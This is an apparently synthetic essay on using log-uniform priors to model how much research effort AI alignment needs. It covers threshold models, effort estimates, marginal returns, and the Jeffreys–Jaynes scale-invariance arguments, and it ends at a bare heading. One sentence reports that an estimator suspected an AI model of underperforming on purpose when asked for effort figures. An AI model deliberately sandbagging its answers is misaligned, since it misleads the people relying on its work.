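# Log-uniform priors over the total research effort needed to solve AI alignment

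## Research effort as an unknown quantity

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems, including ones that come to exceed human abilities, to pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Nobody knows how much research the problem needs, even to the nearest power of ten. The total could be twice what researchers have already put in, or a thousand times as much. Anyone planning research still has to assign probabilities to the possible totals, and one proposal is to spread the probability evenly over the powers of ten, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. Judging that proposal requires knowing what counts toward the total, how to measure it, and how much of it researchers have already done.

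### What would count as a solution

Let D be the cumulative research effort at which researchers solve alignment. D depends on what "solve" means. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, builds his definition from two goals. The first is safety, which means avoiding a "loss of control" in which AI systems that seek power without authorisation become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at basically any cognitive task. In his sense, people have solved alignment when they reach both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely draw on those agents' main useful abilities. They have only avoided the problem if they never build such agents, and have handled it if they build them but can safely use them only for, say, mathematics.

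Carlsmith also lists stricter standards, such as being able to scale safely to the most powerful agents possible, doing so while keeping pace with extremely reckless competitors, or being permanently secure against loss of control. D is at least as large under a stricter standard. It is hard to say how much larger, partly because Carlsmith expects anyone who meets his own standard to have safe superintelligent help with the rest. The extra effort might be slight if only human labour is counted, but enormous if AI labour is counted too. Two people who agree on every fact about AI research can therefore differ about D by a factor of ten because they use different standards or count different kinds of labour.

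The problem is unsolved by any of these standards. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, grants that most current language models are pretty well aligned. According to *Alignment is not solved*, the difficulty lies with models so capable that people no longer understand what the models are doing on many tasks.

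### A sharp threshold in an unknown place

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician, proposed a simple model of such problems in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In his threshold model, a problem is completely unsolved until D units of resources have gone into it, and completely solved after that. If everyone knew that D was 50,000 researcher-years, a graph of success against effort would jump from zero to one at 50,000.

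Suppose someone thinks D lies between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, with a 20% chance that it is below 10,000, 30% that it is between 10,000 and 100,000, 30% that it is between 100,000 and 1 million, and 20% that it is higher. Averaging the steps for every possible D, weighted by probability, gives a 20% chance of success by 10,000 researcher-years, 50% by 100,000, 80% by 1 million and 100% by 10 million, with a gradual climb in between. The curve is smooth only because this person does not know where the step is. There is still just one actual step, and an extra year of research adds a small chance of crossing it, not a small piece of a solution. Long stretches without results are therefore compatible with a steadily rising curve.

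Her percentages are a prior, the probability distribution she holds before taking some piece of evidence into account. Suppose she then learns that researchers have spent 10,000 researcher-years without success. She rules out values of D below 10,000 and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, which keeps the ratios between the remaining bands the same. The three remaining bands go from 30%, 30% and 20% to 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. This new distribution is her posterior.

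According to Cotton-Barratt, this update holds only if people can recognise success when they have it. That condition is easily met for a proof of a conjecture, but it is less certain for alignment. *Alignment is not solved* compares future work on systems beyond human understanding to optimising against a test that researchers cannot look at and do not fully trust. A field in that position could solve the problem without noticing, or announce a solution it did not have. The worry is mostly theoretical today, because hardly anyone in the field claims that the work is finished.

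### Which problems fit, and what the model leaves out

The model is for problems that people need to solve only once and that have no close reference class, meaning no set of similar past tasks from which to estimate the effort required. Research questions are the central case. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture in number theory and, closer to alignment, writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasts them with giving a laptop to every child, which is hard but has a cost that can be estimated fairly well, and with proofreading a 100,000-word book, where differences between pages average out. Breaking a research question into parts does not solve the estimation problem, because a single part may account for nearly all the difficulty.

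He also offers a rough test of whether someone is ignorant enough for the approach to apply. For any value X, she should give at most a 30% chance to D lying between X and ten times X. The 30% is adjustable, but at that level she must spread her belief over more than three factors of ten, so a researcher who is sure that alignment needs between 10,000 and a million researcher-years fails the test.

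The all-or-nothing threshold is the most obvious simplification, and Cotton-Barratt agreed in reply to a reader that it is not always a good model of technical progress. It may well fail for alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, regards the risk from misaligned AI as "very elastic to how much people try" and thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could bring it down to 7%. If the risk falls gradually as effort rises, there is no single D. One could define D as the effort that brings the risk below some agreed level, but D would then also depend on the level chosen.

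In a follow-up on whole research fields, Cotton-Barratt argues that when a field contains many disparate problems of widely varying difficulty, each doubling of resources brings roughly the same benefit, much as in the smoothed curve, except near the field's very beginning and end. For example, new drug approvals in the United States have grown roughly linearly while spending on them grew exponentially. If alignment resembles such a field, its returns really are gradual, and the threshold model gets their general form right for the wrong reason. But the argument assumes that each solved problem is worth something by itself. If safety requires every part to work at once, solving half the problems may be worth very little, and the single threshold is the better model.

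The model also assumes that a solution exists. Cotton-Barratt corrects for this by multiplying the chance of success by the probability that one does. If the unsure planner above thinks it 90% likely that alignment is solvable at all, her prior chance of success by 100,000 researcher-years falls from 50% to 45%. Failure so far should also lower the 90% a little. On her numbers, it falls to about 88% after 10,000 researcher-years without success.

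Luck and uneven resources are less troubling. A lucky insight might halve the work and a bad decade might double it, but a factor of two is small when the top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. Cotton-Barratt also expected these complications not to change the estimates by much, though he left a proper treatment for later. I would be slower to dismiss calendar time when planning for a deadline.

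The threshold model implies that 10,000 people working for one year make exactly as much progress as 100 people working for a century, but this is true of few research fields.

### The unit and the scale

Adding up research effort requires a common unit. One such unit is the quality-adjusted researcher-year, which is a year of full-time work by a researcher of a fixed reference productivity. The non-profit Center for AI Safety uses a similar unit in its cost-effectiveness models of training programmes, defined as 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. Other people's work is converted into this unit at the rate a funder would accept in a trade. If a funder would trade three hours of a beginner's work for one hour of the scientist's, three beginners working full-time for a year produce one unit.

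Two of the Center's other adjustments fit D badly. Its models count research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, but a year of work counts equally toward a cumulative threshold whenever it is done. They also weight research by its relevance, which is hard to set for D because nobody can be sure which lines of work will lead to a solution until there is one. Someone who believes that most alignment research so far has been irrelevant would put the effort already spent at a small fraction of the usual figure. Work by AI systems also has to be converted into the same units, and it could eventually make up most of the total.

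An ordinary axis shows a range this wide poorly, because everything below 1 million researcher-years falls in the first tenth of an axis running from zero to 10 million. A logarithmic scale gives equal lengths to equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as long as the step from 1 million to 10 million. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude. The midpoint between 1,000 and 10 million on this scale is 100,000, their geometric mean (the square root of their product), while the ordinary midpoint is about 5 million. A field that has spent 10,000 researcher-years is a quarter of the way along the logarithmic scale but only about a thousandth of the way along the ordinary one.

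### How much effort has gone in so far

The figure of 10,000 comes from Roger Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026). It is meant to count full-time equivalents since 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published an early treatment of the subject. The count covers universities, companies, government institutes and independent researchers, including a share of anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety. No survey measures this, so Dearnaley asked Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT models for rough estimates, most of which started from a headcount by Stephen McAleese.

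| Model | Basis | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | McAleese's stricter criteria | 5,000–7,500 |
| ChatGPT | Mainly McAleese's data, wider criteria | 3,500–7,900 |
| Claude | Mainly McAleese's data, wider criteria | 3,800–12,600 |
| Claude | McAleese plus other sources, first run | 4,500–12,000 |
| Claude | McAleese plus other sources, second run | 5,300–8,700 |
| ChatGPT | McAleese plus other sources, first run | 9,000–23,000 |
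| ChatGPT | McAleese plus other sources, second run | 12,000–26,000 |

Dearnaley took the lowest and highest estimates made under the wider criteria, added 100 to 1,200 person-years for theoretical work on how language models learn, and arrived at about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean near 10,000. The gap between the two families comes mostly from the multiplier each applied to McAleese's numbers to account for people McAleese had missed. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the gap, which was wide enough that he entertained the idea that one of the models was underperforming on purpose. Three of the estimates made under the wider criteria also start lower than the one made under the strict criteria, which is odd because the wider criteria can only add people.

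McAleese's count is easier to check. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations, estimates the staff of each, and puts the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The rows of the technical table add up to 629, or 604 without the organisations that have closed, although the printed total is 645. These figures cover a single year, so cumulative effort has to be estimated from how the field grew. McAleese finds that technical staff grew by about 21% a year. If that rate had always held, the 604 would imply about 3,500 person-years of technical work up to 2025. Non-technical staff grew roughly linearly from 2010, which adds about 3,700. The sum, a little over 7,000, falls within Claude's strict-criteria estimate, but only about half of it is technical research.

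Technical work alone would therefore total 10,000 person-years only if McAleese had missed about two in three researchers. He certainly missed some. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, pointed out that he counts 10 people there when the number is closer to 18, and that he omits many Chinese groups and all academics who do safety research without calling it that. Another reader thought he had counted too many people at some of the policy organisations. The figures also don't adjust for quality, and giving beginners less than full weight would lower the total.

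Still, 10,000 is a usable round number. It might be off by a factor of three in either direction, or half an order of magnitude, but this is small compared with the uncertainty about D.

### Why the shape of the distribution matters

Cotton-Barratt recommends that funders judge an extra investment in research by comparing what they expect to happen with and without it. For many problems the difference is mainly one of timing because, as he notes in *Estimating the cost effectiveness of research*, solvable problems are likely to be solved eventually. A deadline changes the comparison, and Dearnaley thinks alignment has one. He would like the work done within about five years, before AI systems become much more capable than people. At the field's present growth of roughly 20% a year, he calculates, cumulative effort would reach two and a half times its current level by then. At 50% a year,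 it would reach four times the current level.

Starting from 10,000 researcher-years, those two paths end at 25,000 and 40,000. The value of the additional 15,000 depends almost entirely on how the funder spreads her probability over D. If she spreads it evenly over the powers of ten between 10,000 and 10 million, faster growth raises her chance of a solution within five years from about 13% to 20%. If she spreads it evenly over the researcher-years in the same range, her chance rises from 0.15% to 0.3%, and she would do better to look for ways to gain more time. If she is convinced that D lies between 20,000 and 40,000, with every value equally likely, her chance rises from 25% to 100%.

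## What a log-uniform prior says about alignment

A log-uniform prior over D assigns equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so alignment is as likely to need between 20,000 and 40,000 researcher-years as between 2 million and 4 million. A funder who adopts this prior has to choose only two numbers, a and b, the smallest and largest values of D she considers possible.

### The distribution

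Between the endpoints, the probability density at D (roughly, the probability that the threshold falls in one particular researcher-year) is

1 / (D ln(b/a)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Outside the endpoints the density is zero. There are ten times as many researcher-years between 10,000 and 100,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000, but each carries on average a tenth of the probability, so the two ranges come out equal. Dividing by ln(b/a) makes the whole add up to 1. The usual reason for letting the density fall as 1/D is that this treats every scale alike.

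Adding up the density from a to some level of effort z gives the chance of success by z:

ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).

In his article for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt gets the same formula by drawing the prior as a rectangle on a logarithmic axis. The chance of success by z is the share of the rectangle's area to the left of z.

The median is √(ab), the effort at which this chance reaches one half. The mean is the integral of D times the density from a to b. The D cancels the 1/D in the density, leaving the constant 1/ln(b/a), so the mean is (b − a)/ln(b/a).

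In the running example, a is 1,000 and b is 10 million, so ln(b/a) is about 9.21 and each of the four orders of magnitude has a 25% probability. The median is 100,000 researcher-years. The mean is about 1.09 million, nearly eleven times the median, because 90% of it comes from the top order of magnitude. The mean is a poor guide to the typical case, since D has a 76% chance of being below it.

A flat prior on D itself, which gives every researcher-year between 1,000 and 10 million the same probability, puts about 90% of the probability above 1 million, because 9 million of those researcher-years lie there. Someone who adopts this prior out of modesty, because it looks at least as neutral as the log-uniform one, is in effect about 90% sure that alignment needs at least a hundred times the work done so far.

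| D in researcher-years | Log-uniform, at the outset | Log-uniform, after 10,000 without success | Flat, at the outset | Flat, after 10,000 without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | 25% | 0% | 0.09% | 0% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 25% | 33.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100,000–1 million | 25% | 33.3% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 million–10 million | 25% | 33.3% | 90% | 90% |

### What 10,000 researcher-years of failure change

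After 10,000 researcher-years without success, the log-uniform prior's lowest order of magnitude is ruled out, and the probability of each of the remaining three rises from one quarter to one third. The flat prior barely changes, because it gave less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success by this point.

If z is the effort already spent, the chance of success by some later level y is now ln(y/z)/ln(b/z). This doesn't depend on the lower endpoint a, so two people who started with lower endpoints of 100 and 5,000 researcher-years now agree on this chance if they share the same upper endpoint b.

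Failure also increases the expected amount of work remaining, as measured by the median. After researchers have done 10,000 years of work without solving alignment, the median of D rises from 100,000 to about 316,000, so the median amount of work still to do roughly triples. This happens because the failure rules out every case in which 10,000 years or less would have been enough, and the work done is small compared with most of the range.

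The longer alignment remains unsolved, the more likely the next doubling of total effort is to solve it. There are about 13.3 doublings between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and each initially has a 7.5% chance of containing the solution. If the problem is still unsolved after 10,000 researcher-years, about ten doublings remain, and each has a 10% chance. In general, if the problem is unsolved after z researcher-years and the prior's upper bound is b, the next doubling has a ln 2/ln(b/z) chance of success.

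The chance per doubling is equal only when every doubling is judged from the same point in time. Someone who judges them when the field has reached 10,000 without success gives 10% to the step from 10,000 to 20,000 and 10% to the step from 20,000 to 40,000. But if the field reaches 20,000 and still fails, she will then give the next step about 11%, because one fewer doubling is left to share the probability. The chance per doubling rises with each failure entirely because she is certain that D cannot exceed b.

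### Diminishing returns

The value of one more researcher-year follows from the same formula. Adding a small amount of effort h to z gives a chance of success of ln((z + h)/z)/ln(b/z). When h is small compared with z, ln((z + h)/z) is very nearly h/z. Dividing by h gives the marginal return, which is the chance of success per extra unit of effort:

1 / (z ln(b/z)).

At 10,000 researcher-years, this is about 1 in 69,000. Most of the later decline comes from the factor 1/z, since each extra year of work is a smaller share of a larger total.

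| Effort spent without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance that the next researcher-year succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 69,000 |
| 100,000 | 15% | 1 in 460,000 |
| 1 million | 30% | 1 in 2.3 million |

Buying a one-percentage-point chance of success costs about 715 researcher-years at present. If the field reached 100,000 without success, it would cost about 4,700.

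The marginal return falls until effort z reaches b/e (with e about 2.72), or 3.7 million researcher-years in the running example, because z ln(b/z) is largest there. Beyond that point it rises again, and it grows without limit as effort approaches b. This rise is not a serious forecast, because a planner who reached 9 million researcher-years without a solution would sooner conclude that she had set b too low, or that the problem has no solution, than that success was imminent.

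Under the flat prior, the marginal return is 1/(b − z), or about 1 in 10 million today, and it rises slowly from the start. Under the log-uniform prior, the next researcher-year is worth about 145 times as much, and the year after it is worth slightly less.

An obvious objection to a figure like 1 in 69,000 is that people usually know more than that they have failed so far. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of fusion, where even someone very unsure of the total difficulty can see that an extra $100 today will not produce a working reactor today. An alignment researcher can be just as sure that nobody will solve the problem this week. Cotton-Barratt answers that a funder should care about the counterfactual effect of an investment, and that stretches of work with little visible chance of success matter much less to that effect.

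In the example with a deadline, the field will have done 25,000 researcher-years of work by the time it needs a solution, so one extra year today makes the total 25,001. That year matters only if the effort needed to solve alignment falls between those two totals. The relevant density is therefore the one at 25,000, which gives a funder reasoning today about a 1 in 173,000 chance that the extra year matters. If the field will reach 40,000 anyway, the chance is 1 in 276,000. Being certain that nothing will happen this week hardly affects either number.

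### Doublings in arguments about AI safety

People who estimate the value of AI safety work have reasoned this way, often without writing down a full prior. One online estimate of the value of a career in the field assumed that alignment researchers had a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, not the marginal one, which is what matters. The commenter thought the chance of success with 500 people was much more than half the chance with 1,000. They recommended spreading one's credence over a number of doublings of cumulative quality-adjusted effort, for instance as a fixed percentage reduction in risk per doubling over some range. The estimate's author accepted the point and added a correction.

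In the running example, going from 10,000 to 40,000 researcher-years raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, an average of 1 in 150,000 for each added year. The last of those years adds only 1 in 276,000, so the average overstates that year's contribution by a factor of almost two.

The commenter considered a relative risk reduction of 5 to 10% for the next doubling. The running example gives 10%, at the top of that range, if failing to solve alignment means disaster. Under a log-uniform prior, the chance of solving alignment in the next doubling, if it is still unsolved, rises with each doubling, whereas removing a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each time keeps that chance constant. The difference is small over three doublings. Starting from 10%, a constant rate gives a 27% chance of success, and the log-uniform prior gives 30%.

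Another participant doubted that any such curve could be right. Someone might believe that a brilliant researcher will never solve alignment alone, but that an organisation built around that researcher could. The curve would then have bends, and returns might even increase for a while. The objection is to treating effort as one quantity that can be added up, so changing the endpoints would not answer it.

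Cotton-Barratt (2015) applies this prior more formally in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a Future of Humanity Institute report. He asks how to divide safety work between scenarios in which roughly human-level general AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") and those in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). The value of a little extra work on the safety problem in either scenario is the probability of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Since people have very little idea how difficult either problem is, he assumes that the chance of success is very approximately linear in the logarithm of the resources. The chance that a little extra work solves the problem is then proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people will have done by the time they need the solution.

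Under a log-uniform prior, an extra year of research matters more for an early deadline than for a late one, because less work will have been done by the early one. If the field would reach 25,000 researcher-years by the early deadline and 250,000 by the late one, an extra year is ten times as likely to be decisive for the early deadline.

To put numbers on the comparison, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. Each estimate is a ratio between the two problems, and he used the medians:

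| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of facing the problem, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work done by the deadline, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 3 | 1–10 |

In his first model, extra work now has no effect on how much work others do. Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable, although that problem is much less likely to be the one people face. In the second model, extra work leads others to do more, so a 1% increase in the total work done so far also raises the total at the deadline by 1%. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same chance of success whether the total is 25,000 or 250,000. The value of extra work therefore depends on how much has already been done rather than on when the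 deadline falls. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models, and concluded only weakly that the field should pay more attention to early scenarios. He had only eight estimates for the first ratio and five for each of the others, and they varied widely. With the other medians held fixed, the result of 3.3 falls to 0.46 using the lowest estimate of the ratio of total work and rises to 9.9 using the highest. The estimates also date from 2015, when he wrote that almost everyone thought AI much more likely to come later than soon. A reader who now thinks early and late AI equally likely would get 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, both of which favour early scenarios.

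The width of the range people assign to the difficulty matters much less. In the full model, the marginal return is inversely proportional to the number of orders of magnitude in that range. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the comparison changes by only a factor of two, which is why he left this term out of the simple version.

The logarithmic form matters a great deal, and Cotton-Barratt admits at the end of his appendix that it "was doing quite a bit of work". Under a flat prior on D, an extra year is worth about the same at every total, so the factor of ten disappears and the first model gives 0.33 instead of 3.3. Work on the later problem would then be three times as valuable as work on the earlier one, even with the same estimates of timing and relevance.

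### A modest claim and a strong one

These arguments about alignment only need probability to be roughly even per doubling over the range of effort that a decision might affect, not all the way from 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt's original proposal claims only that a wide, smooth distribution is "locally flat" on a logarithmic scale. He reasons that deep uncertainty smooths the curve out, and that a curve spread over several orders of magnitude cannot be very steep anywhere. He also says that the approximation is never exactly true, and that the curve cannot be flat everywhere, because an even spread over an endless logarithmic scale does not add up to 1.

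The strong claim is that the distribution is flat between two chosen endpoints. Cotton-Barratt offers this box-shaped distribution as a convenience for people who want a complete distribution. In his illustration, it is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. He considers this crude but possibly better than many existing estimates.

The strong claim is false of the planner who began with 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% on the four orders of magnitude, since she gives each of the middle two 1.5 times the probability of each end. But she gives the same 30% to 10,000–100,000 researcher-years as to 100,000–1 million. If she spreads that probability evenly on a log scale within each band, the modest claim holds for her over the next hundredfold increase in effort. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, she gives the next doubling an 11% chance of success, compared with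 10% under the box. This difference is negligible for a decision about the next few years of funding.

The modest claim doesn't determine the size of the returns. If p is the chance that the next doubling succeeds, local flatness gives a marginal return of p/(z ln 2), but p has to come from somewhere else. A funder who puts p at 5% gets about 1 in 139,000 for the next researcher-year, half the figure in the running example, and her prior can be just as locally flat. The running example's 10% comes from the strong claim together with an upper bound b of 10 million, as do the median of 316,000 researcher-years and the one-in-three chance that alignment needs more than a million.

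Even local flatness can fail when people know something definite about one end of the range. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and one predictable part. If solving alignment were certain to include 15,000 researcher-years of routine testing, D could not be below 15,000, and much of the probability might cluster just above it. He also considers a slow method that is sure to work. If such a method existed for alignment and would take 100,000 researcher-years, D could not exceed 100,000, and the probability would spike at that value.

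The case for applying either claim to alignment rests mainly on the general argument about problems of unknown difficulty. The 2015 report takes the logarithmic form from the earlier article because AI safety seems to be such a problem, and derives nothing from the content of alignment research. Given how little agreement there is on how hard alignment is, that is a fair reason for a broad prior, but a weaker reason for a flat one. The planner with 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% is also unsure of D to within several powers of ten, and being that uncertain gives her no reason to move to 25% each.

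## The argument from scale invariance

This planner would have a reason to move to 25% each if she knew nothing about the scale of D. The argument's first premise is that nobody knows that scale. Its second is that someone with no knowledge of scale should hold the same prior after multiplying D by any constant, because the new quantity looks no different to her. Only a density proportional to 1/D stays the same under every such multiplication, so her prior should be proportional to 1/D.

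### Deriving 1/D

Let f be the density of D, and multiply D by a positive constant c to get a new quantity, cD. If D lies in some narrow range, cD lies in a range c times as wide, and the two ranges must have the same probability. The density of the new quantity at the point cD is therefore f(D)/c. Someone with no knowledge of scale is supposed to have the same density function for both quantities, so this must also equal f(cD). Setting the two equal gives

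f(D) = c f(cD), for every D and every c.

Setting D = 1 in the equation gives f(1) = c f(c), or f(c) = f(1)/c. Since c can be any positive number, the density at any value must be a constant divided by that value, so the 1/D rule is the only solution.

The argument requires the equation to hold for every c. Suppose the planner accepts it only when c is 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each order of magnitude must then get the same probability, but she can distribute it within an order of magnitude however she likes, as long as she repeats the pattern in all the others. For example, she could put three quarters of it on the lower half of each order of magnitude, measured on a log scale.

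### Jeffreys and Jaynes

The rule is usually credited to Harold Jeffreys. His *Theory of Probability* (1948; first published in 1939) proposes that if a quantity might have any value from zero to infinity, someone who knows nothing else about it should spread their probability evenly over its logarithm.

His main example was the standard error, which measures the typical size of a measurement error. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had given it a flat prior. But if a flat prior extends to infinity, the weight below any number is finite and the weight above it is infinite. Someone who holds this prior is therefore certain that the standard error exceeds a kilometre, or any other length, so the prior does not represent ignorance.

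Jeffreys defended the logarithmic rule partly by showing that it gives the same answer for a quantity and for its powers. He also argued from physical dimensions. The prior density of a length cannot be the sine of the length, because sines are defined only for dimensionless numbers. Nor can it depend on how the length compares with some fixed length, because anyone who knew which fixed length to use would already know something about the answer. That leaves only powers of the length. An exponent greater than −1 makes it certain that the length exceeds any given finite value, and an exponent less than −1 makes it certain that the length falls short of it. At exactly −1, the weights above and below every value are both infinite, so their ratio is undefined. Jeffreys welcomed this as a way of saying that one knows nothing.

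The physicist Edwin Jaynes replaced this with a more general argument in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). He began from the principle that people should assign the same prior probabilities in two problems where they have the same prior information. He imagined two observers, Mr. X and Mr. X′, who want to know the rate λ of the same random events but whose watches run at different speeds, so their values for the rate differ by a constant factor q. Because they are watching the same events, their priors must agree once the units are converted. Jaynes argued that they must also use the same function f for their priors, because both are completely ignorant of the time scale. Together these conditions give f(λ) = q f(qλ), which is the equation above.

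Jaynes called the method transformation groups. One lists the changes that turn a problem into an equivalent problem, and requires the prior to keep the same form under all of them. The method also led him to correct the usual reading of Jeffreys. The 1/D rule applies only to a scale parameter, meaning a number that stretches or shrinks the distribution of the data without changing its shape. Being positive is not enough, because a simple formula can turn a quantity that takes any positive or negative value into one that is always positive, and the 1/D rule would then give the wrong prior.

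D passes this test under the threshold model. Whether researchers have succeeded after z researcher-years depends only on the ratio of z to D, so doubling both leaves the outcome unchanged. D fails the test if part of the work has a known size, such as the 15,000 researcher-years of routine testing imagined earlier. The scale parameter would then be the uncertain remainder, D − 15,000, and the 1/D rule would apply to that instead of D.

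### Changing units and changing the problem

Nothing about alignment depends on whether people count effort in researcher-years or researcher-months. This freedom to choose units rules out no prior, so 1/D does not follow from it. The planner with 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% can restate her belief in months by giving 20% to the range from 12,000 to 120,000 researcher-months, 30% to the range from 120,000 to 1.2 million, and so on. Her belief stays the same, and anyone with any other prior could convert it the same way.

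Jaynes also required the same numbers to have the same probabilities in both units. The planner would have to think that D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-months, or about 83 to 833 researcher-years, as between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years. But she gives these ranges probabilities of 0% and 20%. She disagrees with Jaynes about how hard alignment might be, and no convention about units can settle that. He needs the premise that multiplying the true difficulty by a constant leaves our state of knowledge unchanged.

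In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), the philosopher John Norton denies that Jaynes's two observers are in the same state of knowledge, because they know how their units are related. If one measures a time in minutes and the other in seconds, the first knows that his number will be one sixtieth of the second's. Norton allows that it may be plausible to ignore this difference, but he thinks plausibility is a weaker basis for a prior than a perfect symmetry would be.

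Norton illustrates a perfect symmetry with a mixture of wine and water. We know only that the ratio of water to wine is between one half and two, so the ratio of wine to water is too. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, and swapping them again restores the original, so the two problems are indistinguishable. This symmetry requires each range of ratios to have the same probability as the range of their reciprocals. The 1/x density meets that condition, but Norton notes that arbitrarily many other densities do too.

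The corresponding condition for D, centred on 100,000 researcher-years, is that D is as likely to be ten times that figure as a tenth of it. The planner already meets this condition if she spreads her probability evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band, because her percentages are the same listed from the smallest band up or from the largest band down. Norton's secure kind of symmetry therefore gives her no reason to change them. Jaynes's kind would give her a reason only if she accepts that knowing how large a researcher-year is makes no difference.

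### What people already know about the scale

A funder who saw an estimate of D in an unfamiliar unit would be close to the ignorance that Jaynes describes, because she could not tell whether 50,000 was a lot. But people who discuss alignment know what a researcher-year is. One person contributes about 40 of them in a working life. If the roughly 1,100 people in McAleese's count of the field all worked for 40 years, they would contribute 44,000.

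These facts make some values of D absurd. If D were 0.01 researcher-years, about 20 hours of full-time work, someone would already have solved alignment. Multiplying the range in the running example by a million gives 1 billion to 10 trillion researcher-years. The two ranges are not interchangeable, because 8 billion people working full-time would need 1,250 years to do 10 trillion researcher-years of work.

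Jaynes accepted this kind of limit. He wrote that a change of scale from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy does not turn any earthly problem into an equivalent one, and that in practice people always know something about scale. Jeffreys noted that an experimenter's choice of instrument implies a rough idea of the standard error, since the instrument has to be fine enough to detect the errors and cover the range of the observations. Choosing to measure D in researcher-years, rather than in minutes or in centuries of work by the whole human race, likewise implies a rough idea of D.

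It is less clear whether career length and workforce size are evidence about which values are more likely within the range that people take seriously. The number of alignment researchers determines how quickly the field accumulates effort, but having few researchers does not make the problem harder. Career length might matter more directly. If one person cannot learn everything the solution requires in a working life, several people have to share the knowledge, and the total effort may rise sharply. But 1,000 researcher-years is already 25 working lives, so this threshold probably falls below the whole range in the running example. Knowledge about scale is therefore a good reason to exclude extreme values of D, but only a weak reason to favour one part of the middle over another.

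### Scale-free priors that are not log-uniform

People also use "scale-free" for a weaker property than the one in the derivation. They require only that the density keep its form up to a constant factor when D is multiplied by c:

f(cD) = h(c) f(D),

where h(c) may depend on c but not on D. Every power law satisfies this. If f(D) is proportional to 1/D^s, then multiplying D by c multiplies the density by 1/c^s everywhere, whatever the exponent s. The log-uniform prior is the case in which s is 1.

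The exponent s makes a large difference. Under a power law, each order of magnitude gets 10^(1−s) times the probability of the one below it. The table below gives three cases, each limited to the range from 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years.

| Exponent s | 1,000–10,000 | 10,000–100,000 | 100,000–1 million | 1 million–10 million | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, after 10,000 without success |
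|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 22% | 69% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 22% | 7% | 2% | 30% |

Someone who says only that her prior should be scale-free could choose any of these priors before applying the cut-offs, and her chance of success in the next doubling could differ by a factor of more than twenty depending on which one she chose.

Jaynes seems to exclude all exponents except 1, but his reasoning has a gap. Suppose Mr. X and Mr. X′ both use 1/√λ, each for the rate in his own unit. After conversion, their weightings differ by a constant factor. This factor has no meaning, because the total weight is infinite in both cases and cannot be scaled to 1. Lecture notes from Duke University make the general point that such a weighting expresses relative plausibility through ratios, in which any constant cancels. The two observers therefore agree about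 the odds between any two ranges, even though the function they share is not 1/λ.

Jaynes gets a unique answer because he requires the constant factor to be exactly 1. For alignment, this requires D to be as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Anyone who doubts that the orders of magnitude are equally likely will also doubt that the factor must be exactly 1.

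Jeffreys also chose the exponent −1 because every other exponent makes people certain that the quantity is above, or below, any value they name. This is a good reason when the range runs from zero to infinity. But once the planner has decided that D lies between 1,000 and 10 million, all three rows of the table are ordinary probability distributions, and none makes her certain that D is above or below a particular value within that range. If the density falls faster than 1/D, she does not even need an upper limit. The log-uniform prior needs both limits to be usable, but once they are set, Jeffreys's reason for preferring it no longer applies.

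In his article for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt took ignorance of scale to require a power law, but left the exponent open. He offered the log-uniform prior only as an approximation. He found it hard to see how anyone could work out the exponent from first principles, and suggested estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have already solved. After z units of effort without success, a power law with an exponent above 1 becomes a Pareto distribution. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had also defended this form in *Predicting AGI*, partly on dimensional grounds.

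### Why 1/D over all positive values is not a probability distribution

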